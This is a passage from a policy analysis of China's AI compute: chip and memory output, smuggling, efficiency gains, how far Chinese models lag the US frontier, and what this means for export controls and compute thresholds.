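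Mixing up dies and chips has caused confusion. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. At two dies per chip, that would be at most 800,000 chips, so it doesn't confirm Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips. Every row in a projection should therefore give the number of chips, the chip model and the H100e separately.

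Each figure also needs both its publication date and the period it describes. Even companies' own statements go out of date quickly. On 17 November, Nvidia's chairman said the board did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang (Mathur 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). Huang was chief executive again six days later.

### Indicators to watch

| Indicator | Where to find it | Effect on the projection |
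|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafer starts and yields | CXMT's stock-market filings, SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI, trade press | Higher figures raise Chinese production about five months later or more |
| Ascend shipments, by model | Huawei's announcements, Epoch AI, press reports | More 950DTs raise training capacity; more 950PRs mainly help inference |
| Nvidia's sales to China | Nvidia's quarterly results | Higher sales raise licensed chips, once the chips enter the mainland |
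| US licences | BIS rules, congressional releases | More approvals raise only the upper limit on imports |
| Chinese customs approvals | Reuters, The Information | Large approvals could add the Hong Kong chips within months |
| Smuggling prosecutions | US indictments, trade data | A new case raises past smuggling but may lower future smuggling |
| A new largest training run | Developers' statements, Epoch AI's model database | A larger run raises the frontier requirement and lowers China's ratio |

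CXMT's HBM output depends on both its wafer starts and its yield, so if it starts twice as many wafers but its yield halves, Huawei gets no more memory. Reports of trial production should not change the projection until someone finds CXMT's memory in chips that customers have received.

Nvidia's results are the most reliable of these indicators. The company expects no data-centre computing revenue from China in the current quarter, so any such sales would depart from its forecast. The $2.4 billion it earned there in the previous quarter was about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If quarterly sales returned to that level throughout 2027 and consisted only of H200s, China would gain about 320,000 H100e. That is 200,000 more than on the middle path and would raise the pool at the end of 2027 by about 4 per cent.

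Prosecutions are harder to interpret. The Supermicro case raised estimates of past smuggling but may have closed one of the largest routes, so an analyst should change the starting stock and the yearly flow separately. Trade statistics offer a partial check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in those years. If this gap grows, smuggling through Malaysia has probably increased.

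A credible estimate of a new largest training run would change the results most. A run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP completed by mid-2026 would put the frontier on the 4x path, and a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would put it above every path in this projection. The paths are only a factor of two apart in mid-2026, so a rough estimate may not distinguish them, but by mid-2027 they are a factor of four apart. If nobody publishes an estimate, the analyst should keep all three paths, because developers now disclose so little that the lack of an estimate is weak evidence of a slowdown.

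When new evidence arrives, the analyst should change only the row it concerns and recalculate the later years from there. Keeping the old version with its date lets the analyst score the projection afterwards, source by source. An accurate total can hide errors in the estimates for individual sources, as in Grunewald's forecast.

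## What a pool behind the frontier can still train

If China's pool falls behind the frontier, that helps a government that wants to stop a rival from matching the newest models. It helps less if the government wants nobody to have a model above some fixed capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks unaided, because that depends on the pool's absolute size, which grows every year in all three cases of the projection.

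In the middle case, a fifth of the pool could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at the end of 2025 and ten times as much at the end of 2030. If frontier training compute grows 3x a year, the 2025 run would be 1.4 times the size of the frontier run at that date, but the 2030 run would be only 6 per cent of the size of the frontier run by then. Even in the low case, the pool's largest run would grow nearly fivefold.

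### Algorithmic efficiency

These figures leave out improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers measure its growth by how much less compute a fixed capability needs each year. The name is slightly misleading because much of the improvement probably comes from better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues.

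If Chinese and American developers share the gains equally, the ratio between them doesn't change, but any fixed capability takes less compute to reach each year. Suppose the compute needed to match Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, falls 3x a year. A 100-day run of that size at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 145,000 H100e. The last column of the table shows how many such runs the whole middle pool could support at once.

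| Mid-year | Training compute needed (FLOP) | H100e needed | Middle pool (H100e) | Simultaneous runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48,000 | 2.4 million | 50 |
| 2027 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 3.9 million | 240 |
| 2028 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 5.9 million | 1,100 |
| 2029 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 | 9.0 million | 5,000 |
| 2030 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 600 | 14.3 million | 24,000 |

By 2030 the run would need fewer chips than the 758 H100s at which the US rule on remote access starts to apply, so a Chinese company could rent them abroad without anyone needing a licence. The experiments behind the run would take several times more compute, but still only a tiny part of the pool.

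### How fast the requirement falls

The rate of 3x a year is near the bottom of recent estimates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress. One is how fast better methods advance the frontier. The other is catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a fixed threshold, and it may be the faster of the two because followers know the capability is possible and can train on the output of models that have it.

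The standard older estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises it, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, so it misses the gains from reinforcement learning since late 2024.

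*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. To separate better methods from extra compute, Ho and colleagues estimated how much compute alone improves capability by comparing Llama models of different sizes within a generation, which Meta trained with the same recipe. They counted any further improvement over time as efficiency. Using the Llama 2 models, they estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 4x a year, but using the Llama 3.1 models, the estimate is 20x.

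MIRI used a simpler method. For each of a series of capability levels, it plotted the smallest training run that had reached the level so far and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was 16x a year, and a weighted average gave about 60x. Results for single levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x, some based on only two or three models that set a new minimum. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. Removing them lowered the average to 44x and left the median at 16x. The critic's other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and newer models reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to use.

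In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found that the minimum compute a major developer needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025, or at least 6x a year. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency by only about 3.4x a year, and individual companies' own techniques supplied much of the rest. A follower therefore doesn't automatically get the whole gain.

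| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of pre-training | 2.7x | 1.8–6.3x |
| Mertens and colleagues, major developers | at least 6x | none given |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1–50x |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10x | 2–50x |
| MIRI, author's guess for the next year | 20x | 2–200x |

The higher rates can't last long. If the compute needed to match Grok 4 fell 20x a year for five years, one H100 could train an equally capable model in less than five days. It is safer to apply such rates only to the first year or two after a capability appears, when copying is easiest, and to use 3x to 6x a year for longer periods.

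Some evidence also suggests that small training runs benefit less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3x in the smallest runs to 26x in runs thirty times larger, and the change of design accounted for most of the efficiency gained up to 2023. If newer methods behave the same way, the developer with the largest cluster gains most, and the pool falls behind faster than a count of chips suggests. However, the experiments went up to only 10¹⁸ FLOP, and nobody has published a similar test near frontier scale.

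### The window before the pool catches up

Suppose the frontier first reaches a dangerous capability in mid-2028, with a run of 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the 3x path. A fifth of the middle pool could then perform about 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, too little by a factor of 3.3. Let R be that factor, p the yearly growth of the pool (about 1.55 from 2028 to 2030) and a the yearly fall in the compute needed. The pool reaches the capability after

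t = ln R / ln(a × p).

Unlike in the growth-ratio test, the two rates multiply and the frontier's later growth doesn't affect the result, so the pool always reaches the target eventually. The table shows how long that takes for a national effort using a fifth of the pool and for a single developer using 1 per cent, which is about the share used by the largest documented run on Chinese chips.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | With a fifth of the pool | With 1% of the pool |
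|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 years | 9.6 years |
| 3x | 9 months | 2.7 years |
| 6x | 6 months | 1.9 years |
| 20x | 4 months | 1.2 years |

Policies that shrink the pool lengthen this window only modestly. At 3x a year, halving the pool adds about five months. Stopping all its growth from mid-2028 would extend the national effort's wait from nine months to thirteen. Keeping methods secret helps about as much. If new techniques took six months to reach Chinese developers, those developers would need roughly four months longer.

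### How far behind Chinese models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), got a similar result when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model was about two months behind the American frontier on DeepSeek's own benchmarks, but eight months behind on CAISI's. On three mathematics competitions it came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78. It did about as badly on a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles.

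CAISI's parent department also runs the export controls, which is a reason for some caution. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. CAISI's figure is the better guide to general capability, because a developer can't prepare a model for questions the developer has never seen.

The lag also depends on how one turns scores into months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that models come out at intervals and rarely have equal scores. An analyst therefore has to compare a follower with the next American model above it, the one below it, or a fitted trend. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, show how much this choice can matter. Epoch AI puts them four months behind the best closed models on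 average since January 2026, with a gap of 8 ECI points. But it also reports that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take seven months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranks highly in front-end coding, the work of building the visible part of websites and apps, but one ranking is weak evidence that the general lag behind American models has disappeared. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* relied on that ranking in July 2026 when it reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. CAISI has published a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, but its estimate of the model's cyber capability is based on one benchmark with 41 tasks and has a wide margin of error.

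### Why a large gap in compute has meant a lag of months

The gap in compute looks much bigger than seven or eight months. Epoch AI compared the largest Chinese language models with the largest from elsewhere, using data up to January 2025. Training compute had grown 2.9x a year in China since late 2021 and 4.8x a year elsewhere. A different fit gives 3.5x and 4.3x. At the Chinese growth rates, Chinese developers needed one and a half to two years to match the level others had reached, which implies a gap of about 6.5x to 8.4x. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the gap has grown since, but not dramatically.

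The gap in companies' total compute is larger. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American advantage at 10 to 100 times, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

Converting the compute gap into time resolves most of the puzzle. If frontier compute grows 5x a year, American developers had a tenth of their present compute 17 months ago, and they had worse algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the frontier's effective compute (training compute multiplied by efficiency gains) grows 15x a year, and a developer with a tenth of the compute and the same algorithms is only ten months behind. If efficiency improves 6x a year, the lag is eight months. A tenfold gap is therefore consistent with a lag of seven or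 eight months without any special Chinese advantage, as long as Chinese developers have equally good methods. If the true gap is nearer a hundredfold, the same calculation gives a lag of 16 to 20 months, and something else has to explain why the lag is only seven or eight.

Distillation is the strongest candidate. The term is now often used loosely to mean training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way. Researchers needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. One of these, with slightly fewer active parameters than R1, scored 73 per cent on a hard mathematics test, compared with 80 per cent for R1. The smallest scored 29 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute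 a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold.

Distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it helps followers reach capabilities that someone else already has but can't by itself take them past the frontier. American companies can also make it less effective by keeping their best models private or choosing their customers. These limits do little to keep others below a fixed threshold once a model above it is on sale, because that model's answers can help them build another.

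Followers also copy methods. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, an academic team built a similar system from high-level descriptions. It came out within seven months of the original and used about half the training compute, scoring 80 on a standard measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Published methods keep Chinese developers from falling behind in algorithms, but they do little to offset a shortage of chips, because American developers read DeepSeek's papers too.

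Because Chinese developers also train on rented chips, the gap was never as large as the number of chips in China suggests.

Part of the apparent catch-up comes from the choice of benchmarks, as the six-month difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's shows. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers improve most in the categories where they trail. A deficit 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement afterwards, and the pattern held for ten of the twelve developers studied. Some of that improvement is real progress on weak spots, but some may come from preparing for widely watched tests, and a score that was low partly by chance tends to rise the next time anyway.

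The opposing view is that the compute shortage is real but its effects have yet to show. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute and conclude that developers without enough of it will probably fall behind. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because their data end in March 2025 and their best recent model is GPT-4.5, which GPT-5 surpassed a few months later with probably less training compute. Epoch AI's argument fits the present better. It thinks the lag has stayed steady because the overall compute gap has stayed steady, and it expects both to widen as American companies finish their largest data centres. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has also said that the gap may be growing.

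In the projection's middle case, China's share of world compute falls from 9 per cent at the end of 2025 to 2.5 per cent three years later, so a tenfold gap would become about 36-fold. Chinese models should then trail the frontier by roughly 13 to 20 months, depending on how fast frontier compute and algorithms improve. If at the end of 2028 they are still only seven or eight months behind on tests their developers haven't seen, compute matters less than the projection assumes.

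### What this means for chip rules

If a rule is meant to protect the frontier, we can estimate when the old chips stop mattering. Suppose every new AI chip in the world, including every Chinese one, has a governance mechanism from the end of 2027. In the middle case, the ungoverned pool then peaks at 4.8 million H100e and shrinks by 5 per cent a year. On the 3x path, the frontier outgrows the entire pool in about eight months, and within another two years the pool could supply less than a tenth of a frontier run. The total of 2.7 years is at the bottom of the range that Petrie and Aarne allow for old chips to lose their importance. On the 2x path, the frontier takes about 2.4 years just to outgrow the pool.

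Without Beijing's agreement, only American designs would carry the mechanism. A 3x frontier would still outgrow the middle pool, but not until early 2029.

A fixed threshold has no such date. If algorithms improve 3x a year and 5% of chips wear out, even the frozen pool could train a model with 2.85 times the effective compute each year (0.95 × 3). Its capability would hold steady only if owners scrapped two thirds of their chips every year. The danger would end only when the last usable chips failed, years after anyone had added a new one, and that can't happen while the pool is growing.

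The same problem affects rules written in FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, and suggested that regulators would have to handle the growing number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to watch the frontier. A regulator who wants to catch every model above a fixed capability has to lower it instead. If the compute needed to reach that capability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has to drop to about 10²⁵ after two years. An update could give the new limit to chips that count operations, but not to the chips in the pool.

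Chip rules can still delay a rival's access to a dangerous capability, by months for a national effort and by a few years for a single company. The delay's usefulness depends on whether defenders can use it to fix weaknesses, as Aarne and Petrie expect. If no adequate defence exists, the developer of the first model with that capability would have to withhold both the model and its answers.
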